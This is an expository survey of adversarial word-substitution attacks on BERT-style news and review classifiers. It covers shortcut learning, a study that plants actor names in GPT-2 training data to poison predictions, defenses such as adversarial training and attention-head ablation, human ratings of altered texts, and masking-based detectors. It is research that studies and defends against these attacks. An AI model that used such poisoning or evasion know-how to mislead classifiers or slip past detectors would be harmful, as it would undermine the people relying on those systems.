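Xu and colleagues suspect that "Linux" changes the predicted label of so many stories because the classifier learned a superficial correlation, known as a shortcut. In a shortcut, a word tends to occur with one label in the training data, so the model relies on it and gives too little weight to the rest of the text. This explanation leaves open which links between words and labels a model should not use. If they are right, changing the training data should change how strongly a word affects the label.

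### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view of which links are illegitimate. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means:

p(y | word i is present) = 0.5 for every word i

In a competency problem, the label depends entirely on how words combine. For example, "amazing" occurs mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can be negated or sarcastic. If sentiment is a competency problem, the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is an artefact of how people write and collect reviews.

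They model this bias as a person who draws examples from balanced data and rejects some of them. When a negative review contains "amazing", the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. Among the reviews containing the word, the share of positive ones becomes:

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is 0.5 without rejection, 0.67 at r = 0.5 and 1 at r = 1. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias in place and only makes it easier to detect. To find artefacts, Gardner and colleagues compute:

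z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. They found very many artefacts in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, even with a strict threshold that accounts for its 28,000 different words.

Models learn these links. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model similar to BERT that was already trained on SNLI. For each of the three labels, the model's average probability for that label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher on the 50 words with the highest z than on the 50 with the lowest. On a similar task with about a hundred times less training data, the difference was 2.2 points. One-word texts are unnatural, though, and the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

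### Why topics are different

By this test, AG News must contain many artefacts. Suppose, as before, that "Linux" occurs in 5% of the 30,000 Sci/Tech training stories and in 0.1% of the stories in each other class. Then 94% of the 1,590 stories containing it are Sci/Tech, compared with the 25% expected by chance, which gives a z of about 64. The threshold for a vocabulary of 28,000 words is about 5. Even a word that occurs in 10,000 stories, only 28% of them Business, would exceed it, with a z of 6.9.

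The premise behind the test doesn't fit topics well, however. A story's topic is what it is about, and "Linux" is real evidence of that. Simple word counts are enough to classify about 89% of AG News correctly, whereas a classifier that added up the evidence word by word would do no better than chance if no single word were informative. Gardner and colleagues make their claim about tasks that test language understanding. They accept that using "amazing" helps if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, and sorting news usually has that kind of practical goal.

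Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that correlation alone can't identify a shortcut. His toy sentences, such as "The pizza was amazing", are labeled with a sentiment and a target, which is what the sentence is about. If reviewers happen to prefer pizza to sushi, "pizza" predicts positive sentiment, although replacing it with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged. The correlation could reverse among reviewers who dislike pizza. The link between "pizza" and the target is more stable because the word directly determines the target, so the link would break only if the word's meaning changed. A news topic is more like the target than the sentiment, so the link between "Linux" and Sci/Tech is closer to the legitimate link between "pizza" and the target.

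*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes words by two probabilities that relate a word to a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with the label would lose it if another fitting word replaced the original. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with a different label would gain the label if the word were inserted. "Not" often has high necessity but low sufficiency, so even an ideal reader has to use it together with its context. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a model should ignore it.

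"Linux" also scores low on both probabilities. Removing it from a software story usually leaves a story about software, and adding it to a retailer's results still leaves business news. But a classifier shouldn't ignore "Linux" as it should ignore a director's name. Ten technology words usually indicate a technology story, while ten directors' names reveal nothing about whether a review is positive. Both probabilities consider one word at a time, so they miss evidence that several words provide together.

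In topic classification, the fault is that the classifier gives a relevant word too much weight, and ordinary training may do little to correct this. Most stories that contain "Linux" also contain other technology words that already make the classifier confident, so giving "Linux" too much weight barely changes the loss. Business stories that contain "Linux" would lower its weight, but there are few of them.

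### Planting a shortcut in the training data

The clearest evidence that training correlations can produce this kind of influence comes from film reviews. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify two-sentence extracts from reviews. They inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another actor's name into some negative ones. In test reviews, they replaced the original names with the name linked to the wrong label and measured how far accuracy fell.

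Planting names in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 75, lowered accuracy from 77% to 44%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review with the wrong name. An imperfect link also lowered accuracy, by 4 points when each name occurred in 0.1% of the reviews and 80% of its occurrences had the linked label.

An actor's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so the planted correlation must have caused these errors. The cause is less clear for "Linux", because its meaning is relevant to the label and BERT may have learned that meaning in pre-training.

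### Training against one-word changes

If "Linux" has too much weight because Business stories rarely contain it, adding such stories to the training data should help. Xu and colleagues do something close to this in SP-Defense, which changes one word in a training story and keeps the original label. It makes the changes in three ways:

1. Random augmentation replaces a random word with a random word from the vocabulary.
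2. Gradient-based augmentation uses the first-order estimate to choose the swap that should lower the true label's probability most. It starts from the unmasked story, which takes far less computing than EUBA's masked copies.
3. Special-word augmentation replaces a random word with one that is much more frequent in another class.

A word t qualifies as a special word for class y if, for some other class y′:

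log freq(t, y′) − log freq(t, y) > 1

With natural logarithms, this means the word is at least 2.7 times as frequent in the other class. The third method is meant to cover words outside BERT's own vocabulary, which the first two can't insert. Half of each training batch consists of gradient-based changes. For the other half, the program chooses at random between original stories, random changes and special words.

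The researchers compared SP-Defense with random augmentation alone and with A2T, the adversarial training method from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. Adversarial training generates altered texts that attack the current model and trains the model on them with the correct labels. These are the results for BERT on AG News:

| Further training | Accuracy | ρ on test stories | SP-Attack success | CLARE one-word success |
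|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 90.1% | 82.7% | 32.6% |
| Random augmentation | 92.0% | 93.1% | 66.2% | 28.7% |
| A2T | 93.4% | 92.9% | 62.7% | 23.7% |
| SP-Defense | 94.3% | 94.1% | 33.7% | 19.0% |

Random augmentation achieved three quarters of SP-Defense's gain in ρ but only a third of its reduction in SP-Attack's success. Both methods trained the model for the same 20,000 further batches, so extra training alone can't explain the difference. ρ mostly reflects ordinary words, while SP-Attack uses the strongest ones. Random noise therefore seems to prevent many of the weak, scattered flips, but weakening the strongest words seems to take examples chosen to mislead the classifier. This supports the shortcut account for those words.

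Accuracy rose slightly after SP-Defense, which suggests that the classifier did not need to rely so heavily on single words. But of the three augmentations, the published comparison includes only random changes on their own. If special words produced most of the defense's effect, that would suggest that a word's influence comes from links between words and classes. The training may instead have made the model less sensitive to changes of any kind if most of the effect came from gradient-based swaps.

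A2T took 15.0 hours of training on AG News, compared with 1.4 hours for SP-Defense, but it was slightly better against attacks that can change several words. Neither defence does much to stop these attacks. A2T reduced TextFooler's overall success rate from 65.2% to 58.7%, while SP-Defense reduced it to 60.9%. CLARE's rate fell from 84.4% to 79.8% with A2T and to 81.4% with SP-Defense.

Adversarial training may also protect best against the kinds of attack used in training. In the original tests of A2T, a BERT model trained with A2T classified altered texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT model. On short film reviews, it correctly classified 66% of the texts altered by A2T, 58% of those altered by TextFooler and 32% of those altered by BAE.

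### Training for equal word influence

*Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents SIWCon, a method that aims to reduce differences in salience directly. SIWCon ranks the words of each training text by a gradient score and treats the top 40% as important and the bottom 40% as unimportant. It then makes two shortened copies of the text, one missing some important words and the other missing some unimportant ones. An extra term in the loss trains the model to represent the original and both copies similarly, and differently from other texts in the batch. SIWCon doesn't train on any adversarial examples.

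The researchers tested it by attacking 600 reviews from each of three film-review datasets. They also measured how unequal the words' influence was. For this they took the average fall in confidence as the most important words disappear, and subtracted the same average for the least important words. The table gives the results for BERT and TextFooler:

| Dataset | Accuracy under attack, ordinary | Accuracy under attack, SIWCon | Influence gap, ordinary | Influence gap, SIWCon |
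|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 8.3% | 30.7% | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| SST-2 | 12.3% | 19.3% | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| IMDb | 5.7% | 10.3% | 0.036 | 0.031 |

Accuracy under attack rose most where the gap in influence narrowed most, as would be expected if unequal influence makes a model vulnerable. SIWCon lowered accuracy on ordinary short reviews by about 2 points.

A control weakens this conclusion. When Zhan and colleagues removed words at random, accuracy under attack on short reviews still rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. About 14 of the 22 points gained therefore came from making the model tolerate missing words. The rest may come from evening out how much influence each word has.

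Even if the original words all have equal influence, a planted word can still change the prediction if it is strong enough to outweigh the rest of the story. SIWCon's results come from sentiment tasks and attacks that can change many words, so they provide little evidence about the effect of planting "Linux" in a business story.

### Tracing the influence to attention heads

Another approach examines the trained model without changing how it is trained. Each attention layer in BERT has twelve heads, which compute separate weighted mixtures of the words. Researchers can set one head's output to zero to test how much the prediction depends on it.

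In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tested BERT and RoBERTa models that classify texts as toxic or non-toxic. They used Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw dataset and machine-generated statements about minority groups from ToxiGen. They altered these texts with a gradient-guided version of BERT-Attack and kept those that fooled the model. Then they turned off attention heads one at a time to see which removals restored the correct labels.

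On Jigsaw, turning off a single head in BERT's tenth layer raised accuracy on the attacked comments from 0% to 50.5%. Turning off a second head as well raised it to 66.0%, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 94.9% to 94.7%. Training on adversarial examples gave nearly the same accuracy under attack, 65.8%, but reduced accuracy without an attack to 88.7%. To check that the result wasn't specific to the chosen texts, the heads were identified on half of the attacked comments and tested on the other half, where turning off the first head alone gave 50.9%. On ToxiGen, turning off two heads raised accuracy under attack to only 29.1%, compared with 45.3% for training on adversarial examples.

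The Jigsaw result looks less like a repair once toxic and non-toxic texts are considered separately. Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied the share of toxic texts in the test set and turned off the same two heads:

| Share of toxic texts | Gain on attacked texts (points) | Loss on ordinary texts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.5 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 36.4 | 9.6 |
| 90% | 7.3 | 18.6 |

These gains lie almost on a straight line. Extending the line to 0% and 100% implies that turning off the heads corrected the model's label for about 74% of the non-toxic texts that the attack had made look toxic, but for almost none of the toxic texts that it had made look harmless. The heads evidently carry evidence for the toxic label, so without them the model calls fewer texts toxic, altered or not. Turning them off would therefore barely help a moderator catch disguised abuse.

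Eshuijs and colleagues found attention heads with a clearer link to a particular word. A few heads in GPT-2's last two layers paid more attention to the planted actor's name than to a random name, and shifted the prediction towards the label linked to the planted name. Turning off the heads with the strongest effect on the label reduced the damage caused by wrong names from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. This shows where in the model a planted shortcut takes effect. It is unclear whether turning off heads would also work for news topics, where the heads that respond to "Linux" may also handle legitimate technology words.

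### The flips that survive

SP-Defense still left 33.7% of AG News stories open to SP-Attack. The average word could still flip 5.9% of test stories, down from 9.9% before the defense. It could flip only 2.6% of training stories, so the model had partly learned to resist changes to the particular stories it was trained on. The gap was much larger for film reviews, where the average word flipped 0.2% of training reviews and 16.9% of test reviews.

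Some surviving flips may be impossible to remove, because human readers would also find some stories borderline between two topics. Others may be correct, as when "goalkeeper" replaces "minister", and a model that learned to keep the old label there would be wrong. SP-Defense always keeps the old label. Gardner and colleagues instead recommend that edits to training data change the true label about half the time. They found few artefacts in edited yes-or-no questions, where a typical word's label changed in 43% of cases, but no visible improvement in film reviews, where the edits always reversed the label.

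Pre-training may also explain part of what remains. BERT is pre-trained on text about technology before it is fine-tuned on news labels, so a planted "Linux" might point to Sci/Tech even if the word never occurred in the news data. One way to test this would be to fine-tune BERT on AG News without any story that contains "Linux" and then measure the word's κ. A κ still near 49% would mean that the influence comes mainly from the word's meaning and its relation to other technology words, while a large drop would mean that it comes mainly from the word's correlation with the label. None of these experiments included that comparison.

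## Human readers' judgements of the altered texts

SP-Defense keeps the old label on every story it alters, and κ counts every changed prediction as an error. Both practices are correct only if the altered story still belongs to its old topic. Automatic similarity scores can't show whether it does, so several research groups have asked people to read the altered texts. Two of these groups asked their readers different questions and got results that look contradictory. One estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT are invalid, while the other found that readers accepted the original topic for 87% of stories with one changed word.

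### Topic, meaning and wording

Readers can judge whether an altered story keeps its topic, keeps its meaning, and reads as if a person wrote it. These judgements can differ, as some changes to the invented headlines show. The first four rows alter "Retailer's profit climbs as holiday sales beat forecasts", and the last alters "Minister quits after dispute".

| Change | Same topic | Same meaning | Natural wording |
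|---|---|---|---|
| "profit" to "earnings" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "climbs" to "climb" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "holiday" to "online" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "as" to "Linux" | Yes | Unclear | No |
| "Minister" to "Goalkeeper" | No | No | Yes |

A classifier should change its label after the last swap, but changing it after any of the first four is an error.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that a substitution can also change the correct label while keeping the meaning. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" would do this if the task were to tell Modern from Early Modern English. This must be rare in topic classification, because topics are broad and a story can report a different fact and stay in the same section.

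Which checks matter depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to spread a particular false claim has to preserve its meaning. Natural wording matters less if the readers are complicit. Morris and colleagues mention illegally shared documents, whose readers may know the text has been altered and not care.

### Rating single substitutions for meaning

In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues had crowdworkers judge individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT models trained on AG News and Yelp reviews. For each attack, the workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 swaps, each within an 11-word fragment. They scored their agreement that the swap preserved the meaning from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 7 ("Strongly Agree"). The researchers averaged ten ratings per word pair and five per fragment, and treated a swap as valid if its average reached about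 5 ("Somewhat Agree").

| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Valid swaps, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE had the strictest rule on sentence similarity and got the lowest ratings, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that an altered text keeps its meaning. PWWS's ratings fell the most when workers saw the context, because WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and many don't fit the sense used in the text.

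An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every swap is valid. They estimate the share of valid attacks as:

P(valid) = p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of swaps that are valid. For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so a text with one changed word has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has a 6% chance, and a text with nine has almost none. The estimated share of valid attacks is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The claim that 96% to 99% of attacks don't preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

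Most of that failure comes from multiplying the share of valid swaps over many words. By the same ratings, 3% to 24% of one-word flips would be valid. The true shares may be somewhat higher because, as Hauser and colleagues note, all the attacks except PWWS choose the most similar text at the final step, which is the only step in a one-word flip. The shares are also rough, since each is based on 100 swaps. Even so, most one-word flips from these attacks would probably fail a test of whether they preserve the text's meaning.

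Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, reached a similar result without human raters. They examined 26,600 word replacements in 4,140 AG News stories that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense the story used, and 75.4% were synonyms of the word in some other sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits the sense of "recommend" but "urge" does not. A program identified the sense of each original word, so its mistakes probably caused some valid swaps to be counted as bad.

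### Stricter rules and lower success rates

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the changes in a text preserved its meaning. They argue that the wording of the question matters, because people tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. Film and Yelp reviews altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, between "Not sure" and "Agree" and below the pass mark of 4 they had set.

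They then tightened TextFooler's rules until the ratings reached about that level. They raised the minimum similarity between the old word and the new one from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. The 0.98 threshold isn't comparable to Xu and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 because the sentence scores come from different models.

| Task | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Success rate, before | Success rate, after |
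|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word rule accounted for most of the drop in the success rate. Without it, the rate rose again to between 53% and 87%, depending on the task. Some attacks still changed the label under all the rules. One film review advised readers to skip "the film" and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" turned BERT's label from negative to positive.

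These results don't include news, but Hauser and colleagues ran a similar test on AG News. They consider the 0.9 threshold too strict because it rejects many swaps that their workers accepted. They also corrected TextFooler so that it compared each version with the original story instead of the previous version.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | TextFooler's success rate on AG News |
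|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% |

With the uncorrected comparison, the original sentence rule had left the success rate at 85.0%, so it had removed very little.

A low success rate under such rules may mean that BERT handles close synonyms well, or that the attack has almost no replacements to try. Berger and colleagues counted 0.72 possible replacements per word at a threshold of 0.9, which suggests that the lack of replacements matters a lot. The rules also exclude nearly every swap that introduces a topic word, so the success rate measures robustness to synonyms and provides little evidence about flips caused by adding a topic word.

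The automatic rules have flaws too. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words in AG News stories with antonyms lowered sentence similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Average similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or more even when they replaced up to ten words with random common words. A threshold of 0.8 therefore filters out few one-word changes, and human ratings are better evidence. Strict word thresholds also favour changes of word form, such as "film" to "films", which are often ungrammatical. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into grammatical news stories, the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues used detected only 0.97 errors per story.

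### Whether news stories keep their topic

Xu and colleagues took 100 AG News stories for which TextFooler, CLARE and SP-Attack had all changed the classifier's prediction, and had two crowdworkers rate each altered version. The workers scored its fluency and its similarity to the original from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues also asked them directly whether the story's original topic label fit the altered version, and they answered "Agree", "Not Sure" or "Disagree".

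| Attack | Label preserved | Similarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Attack | 87% | 3.47 | 3.39 |
| CLARE | 82% | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| TextFooler | 80% | 3.40 | 3.41 |

None of the attacks reaches the score of 4 that Morris and colleagues require for preserving meaning, and TextFooler's 3.40 is close to the 3.28 it got on reviews. The two sides therefore broadly agree that the alterations often change the meaning. In support of their attack, Xu and colleagues offer evidence that the topic usually stays the same.

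The ranking of the three attacks is less certain. With 200 answers per attack, a 7-point lead over TextFooler could be due to chance. The selection may also favour TextFooler and CLARE, because stories that all three attacks could flip are probably easy ones, on which those two needed fewer changes than usual.

The two workers gave the same similarity score to only 30.7% of the texts and the same fluency score to 33.3%. Their fluency scores differed by 1.59 points on average, and two people choosing scores from 1 to 5 at random would differ by 1.6. The small differences in fluency between the attacks are therefore very weak evidence that one attack produces more fluent text than another. Xu and colleagues report much better agreement on the label, at 83.3%, and call the label question more objective. But about 83% of all answers were "Agree", and two workers answering at random in those proportions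 would match about 70% of the time.

The 87% also lacks a baseline, because the workers didn't rate the unaltered stories. Li, Zhang and colleagues included one in their test of CLARE. They took 300 AG News stories that both CLARE and TextFooler had flipped, and collected five judgements of each. The judges' labels matched the dataset's for 71% of the original stories, 70.1% of TextFooler's texts and 68.0% of CLARE's, so nearly all the mismatches would have occurred without an attack. They attribute the mismatches to the overlap between Business and Sci/Tech.

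The lower figures probably also reflect how the question was asked. People choosing one of four labels will disagree about a story on a software company's earnings, while someone who sees it labelled Business may agree with that label. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes another test, in which volunteers labelled 200 altered AG News texts and matched the dataset's labels 77% of the time.

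One of Li, Zhang and colleagues' AG News examples shows that replacing a word can change a story's meaning without changing its topic. The story reports that Amit Yoran, the US government's "cybersecurity chief", has resigned. CLARE's language model proposed "cryptography" as one replacement for "cybersecurity". The new sentence is false, because Yoran held a different post, so the replacement does not preserve the meaning. But a reader who labelled the original Sci/Tech or World would have no reason to change the label. Another proposal, "intelligence", might lead a reader who had chosen Sci/Tech to change their mind, because the resignation of an intelligence chief sounds like a World story.

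The correct label for their example about the phone company Sprint was doubtful even before the attack. In the story, Sprint is in talks with Qualcomm about using a network that the chipmaker is building to send live television to phones. AG News labels it Sci/Tech. CLARE changed "live" to "cable" and "the chipmaker" to "Qualcomm", and BERT then chose Business. Neither change adds anything about business, so BERT's answer shouldn't depend on them. But the original could also reasonably be labelled Business, because it reports talks between two companies. The changed prediction counts as a successful attack only because the dataset allows one label per story, and it is better evidence that BERT is unstable than that its new answer is wrong.

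### What a larger study of reviews adds

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest of these studies, surveying 378 people about more than 3,000 texts. They used nine attacks on models that classify the sentiment of reviews. Participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones.

| Texts | Correct sentiment label | Suspected of computer alteration |
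|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Participants recognised the original sentiment in TextFooler's altered texts almost as often as in the unaltered ones, but they rated how well its changes preserved meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. This suggests that a text can keep its label while losing some of its meaning, even on a task where the two should be closely linked. With CLARE and BAE, participants recognised the original sentiment only slightly more often than they would by chance, probably because a word proposed by a language model can easily reverse a review's verdict. Such a word is less likely to change a news story's topic, which may be why CLARE did much better with Li, Zhang and colleagues' judges.

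Xu and colleagues got a very different figure for CLARE on film reviews, with 83% of labels preserved. Their figure could be higher because they kept only texts with a similarity above 0.8, or because their workers confirmed a label instead of choosing one.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of changed words and whether the label survived. A one-word attack is therefore not necessarily more likely to preserve the label, since one badly chosen word can reverse a review. Texts with more changes did arouse more suspicion. When Morris and colleagues mixed original and TextFooler-altered film reviews and asked workers which were real, the workers identified 57% of the altered reviews but also wrongly suspected 19% of the originals. One changed word should be harder to notice, although SP-Attack's fluency ratings on news show no such advantage. Dyrmishi and colleagues acknowledge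 that journalism may also differ from reviews because readers expect more formal and careful language.

### Is BERT robust?

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the research on attacks suggests. They base this on the ratings, the stricter rules and a two-step defence. The first step adds altered texts to the training data under their original labels. To alter a text, it uses gradients to find the most important 40% of words, leaving out very common ones, and replaces them with words whose similarity to the originals is above 0.5. In the second step, after training, a program makes eight copies of each incoming story, replaces 40% of the words in each copy with random words from the same kind of list of similar words, and adds up the classifier's scores over the copies.

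| AG News | Ordinary BERT | With added training texts | With both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered stories | 94.6% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| TextFooler's success rate | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
| PWWS's success rate | 16.4% | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| BERT-Attack's success rate | 20.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |

Hauser and colleagues had already required a minimum word similarity of 0.5 for PWWS and BERT-Attack. This requirement alone cut their success rates from 65.0% and 79.4% to the figures in the first column.

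The final column overstates the protection against a determined attacker. The attacks searched for flips without the second step, and the program then processed the texts they had found. Hauser and colleagues don't establish how well an attack would do if it could query the whole system. They also didn't test planted topic words. If the program replaced "Linux" with a similar word such as "Unix", the evidence for Sci/Tech would remain.

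The defence also fits poorly with the paper's strict definition of a valid attack. Its training texts contain many replacements that the paper's own raters would probably reject, yet each text keeps its old label. Hauser and colleagues admit that it is debatable whether such texts are valid inputs. Accuracy on ordinary news didn't fall, which suggests that the old labels were still mostly right. If so, a news story can keep its topic even after losing much of its exact meaning.

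The high success rates of the synonym attacks are therefore mostly an artefact of loose rules if an altered story must keep the original's meaning, but BERT remains easy to fool with one word if the story only has to keep its topic. SP-Attack flips 82.7% of correctly classified stories, and discounting that by the 13% of ratings that didn't confirm the label leaves about 72%. This estimate is rough because it applies ratings of 100 easily flipped stories to every flipped story. But even if readers confirmed the old topic for only half of the altered texts, the attack would still succeed on about two stories in five.

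## Detectors built on the most influential words

People often don't notice anything wrong with a story's topic after a one-word change, so a defender needs another sign that the text was altered. The classifier's own behaviour may provide one. If "Linux" outweighs the other 42 words of a business story, masking it should change the prediction sharply. An ordinary business story has several words that support its label, so masking any one of them should change little. Several detectors use this difference by masking or replacing the most influential words and flagging the text if the prediction changes more than it does for ordinary text. The classifier stays unchanged, so ordinary stories are affected only by false alarms.

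The idea fails if changing an influential word also strongly affects the classifier's predictions for ordinary stories. This may happen when a story is very short and has only one word that indicates its topic, or when a story falls between two topics.

### Masking each word in turn

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, measured the reaction with a score called Word-level Differential Reaction, or WDR. They replace one word with an unknown-word marker, run the classifier again, and compute:

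WDR(i) = s(y*) − [highest s(y) among the other classes]

Here y* is the label predicted for the full text, and s(y) is the logit of class y when word i is missing. The score is the margin that remains without the word, so a negative score means the label changes. Unlike a deletion score, the margin still reflects the loss of a word when the classifier is very confident.

The example is a negative review that calls a film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier then labelled the review positive. The table gives the remaining margin for the predicted label.

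| Masked word | Original review | Altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

The planted word "silly" is decisive in the altered review, while "sick", the word it replaced, hardly mattered in the original. The last two rows show words that the attack left unchanged. Masking one of them, "absolutely", reduces the margin by 0.03 in the original review and by 3.23 in the altered one. In this example at least, the altered text is more sensitive everywhere, not only at the planted words.

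Mosca and colleagues build the detector by sorting a text's WDR scores, padding the list with zeros to a fixed length, and training a classifier on lists from equal numbers of ordinary and altered texts. They use XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, but five other types of classifier do nearly as well. Sorting discards the words and their positions, so the detector learns only from the values of the scores.

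One version of the detector was trained on 2,400 AG News texts, half of them altered by PWWS to fool DistilBERT, and tested on balanced sets of about 500. Its F1 score, which combines the share of altered texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 93.6 on DistilBERT and 92.5 on BERT. On DistilBERT texts altered by other attacks, it was 95.7 for TextFooler and 86.4 for BAE. The detector caught 94.5% of BAE's texts, so the lower score must come from false alarms, which by these figures occurred on more than a fifth of the unaltered texts.

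Mosca and colleagues also found that their detector relied most on the first three scores in the list. They attribute this to the fact that attacks usually need to change only two or three words. But detectors trained on other texts reached an F1 of only about 75 on short film reviews. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short text may naturally contain a few words that decide the label, just as an altered text does.

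A lower alarm threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary texts. On long film reviews, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.15 raised the share of altered texts caught from 95.2% to 98.4% and the share of ordinary texts flagged from 10.5% to 17.7%. The method is also slow, because it runs the classifier once for every word.

### Sharing the credit between words

Masking one word at a time underrates words that provide similar evidence. Suppose a classifier assigns Business a probability of 0.87 when a story contains both "profit" and "earnings", 0.85 with either one alone, and 0.25 with neither. Each word then has a deletion score of 0.02, although masking both lowers the probability by 0.62.

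Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging a word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added to the text. If "profit" comes first it adds 0.60, and if it comes after "earnings" it adds 0.02, so its Shapley value is 0.31. "Earnings" gets the same value, and the two add up to 0.62. An exact calculation for a 43-word story would cover all of the almost nine trillion subsets of its words, so programs estimate the values from a sample.

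Detectors for altered images had already used patterns in Shapley values, and Huber and colleagues applied the approach to word-level attacks on text classifiers in 2022. Their detector is a classifier trained on the Shapley values of ordinary and altered texts. A planted word should stand out because it supports the predicted label while much of the story opposes it. In principle, Shapley values describe a news story better than deletion scores do, because many words in a typical story point to the same topic.

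### Masking the words with the largest gradients

Gradients give a faster way to choose the words. Moon, Joty and Chi (2022), in *GradMask*, describe a detector that needs one backward pass and two forward passes, whatever the length of the text:

1. Compute the loss for the label that the classifier predicted, and the length of its gradient at each word's embedding.
2. Mask the K words with the longest gradients, all at once. K was between 1 and 3 in the tests.
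3. Run the classifier on the masked text and square the change in its confidence: w = [p(y* | x) − p(y* | masked x)]²
4. Flag the text if w is above a threshold.

The method assumes that an attacker chose words through a careful search, so masking them should undo much of their effect, while the context of an ordinary text makes up for a few missing words. With three words masked, the average w for a RoBERTa news classifier was 0.51 on altered stories and 0.04 on ordinary ones. The method requires setting a threshold but not training a separate detector.

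The table shows the AUROC that Moon and colleagues report for BERT on AG News. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen altered text higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Attack | Attack success rate | AUROC | Ordinary stories flagged when the detector catches 95% of altered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 87.0% | 95.6% | 11.0% |
| PWWS | 66.0% | 95.0% | 15.1% |
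| BAE | 12.4% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
| A2T | 10.0% | 75.6% | 65.8% |

The attacks that succeed most often are the easiest to detect. Moon and colleagues suspect that strong attacks choose the crucial words more carefully, so masking those words disrupts the attack more. Alternatively, weak attacks may succeed mainly on stories that were already close to another topic. The test compares each altered story with its own original, and a borderline original will also react strongly to masking, which makes the two harder to tell apart. This would also explain WDR's false alarms on BAE.

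One control experiment complicates the simple picture in which the wrong label depends on a planted word. Instead of using the gradient ranking, it masked every word in turn and took the largest change in confidence as w. This should find the planted word more reliably, but on 100 news stories and their altered versions the AUROC fell from 94.0% to 73.7%, because the average w of the ordinary stories rose from about 0.03 to 0.41. Since w can't exceed 1, an average of 0.41 means that in at least a fifth of the ordinary stories, masking one word changed the confidence by more than 0.25. Many unaltered stories would then also contain a word that the classifier's confidence depends on. This result is hard to reconcile with WDR, which also masks every word and does well on news. WDR may do better because it uses the changes from all the words and not just the largest, and 100 stories is a small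 sample.

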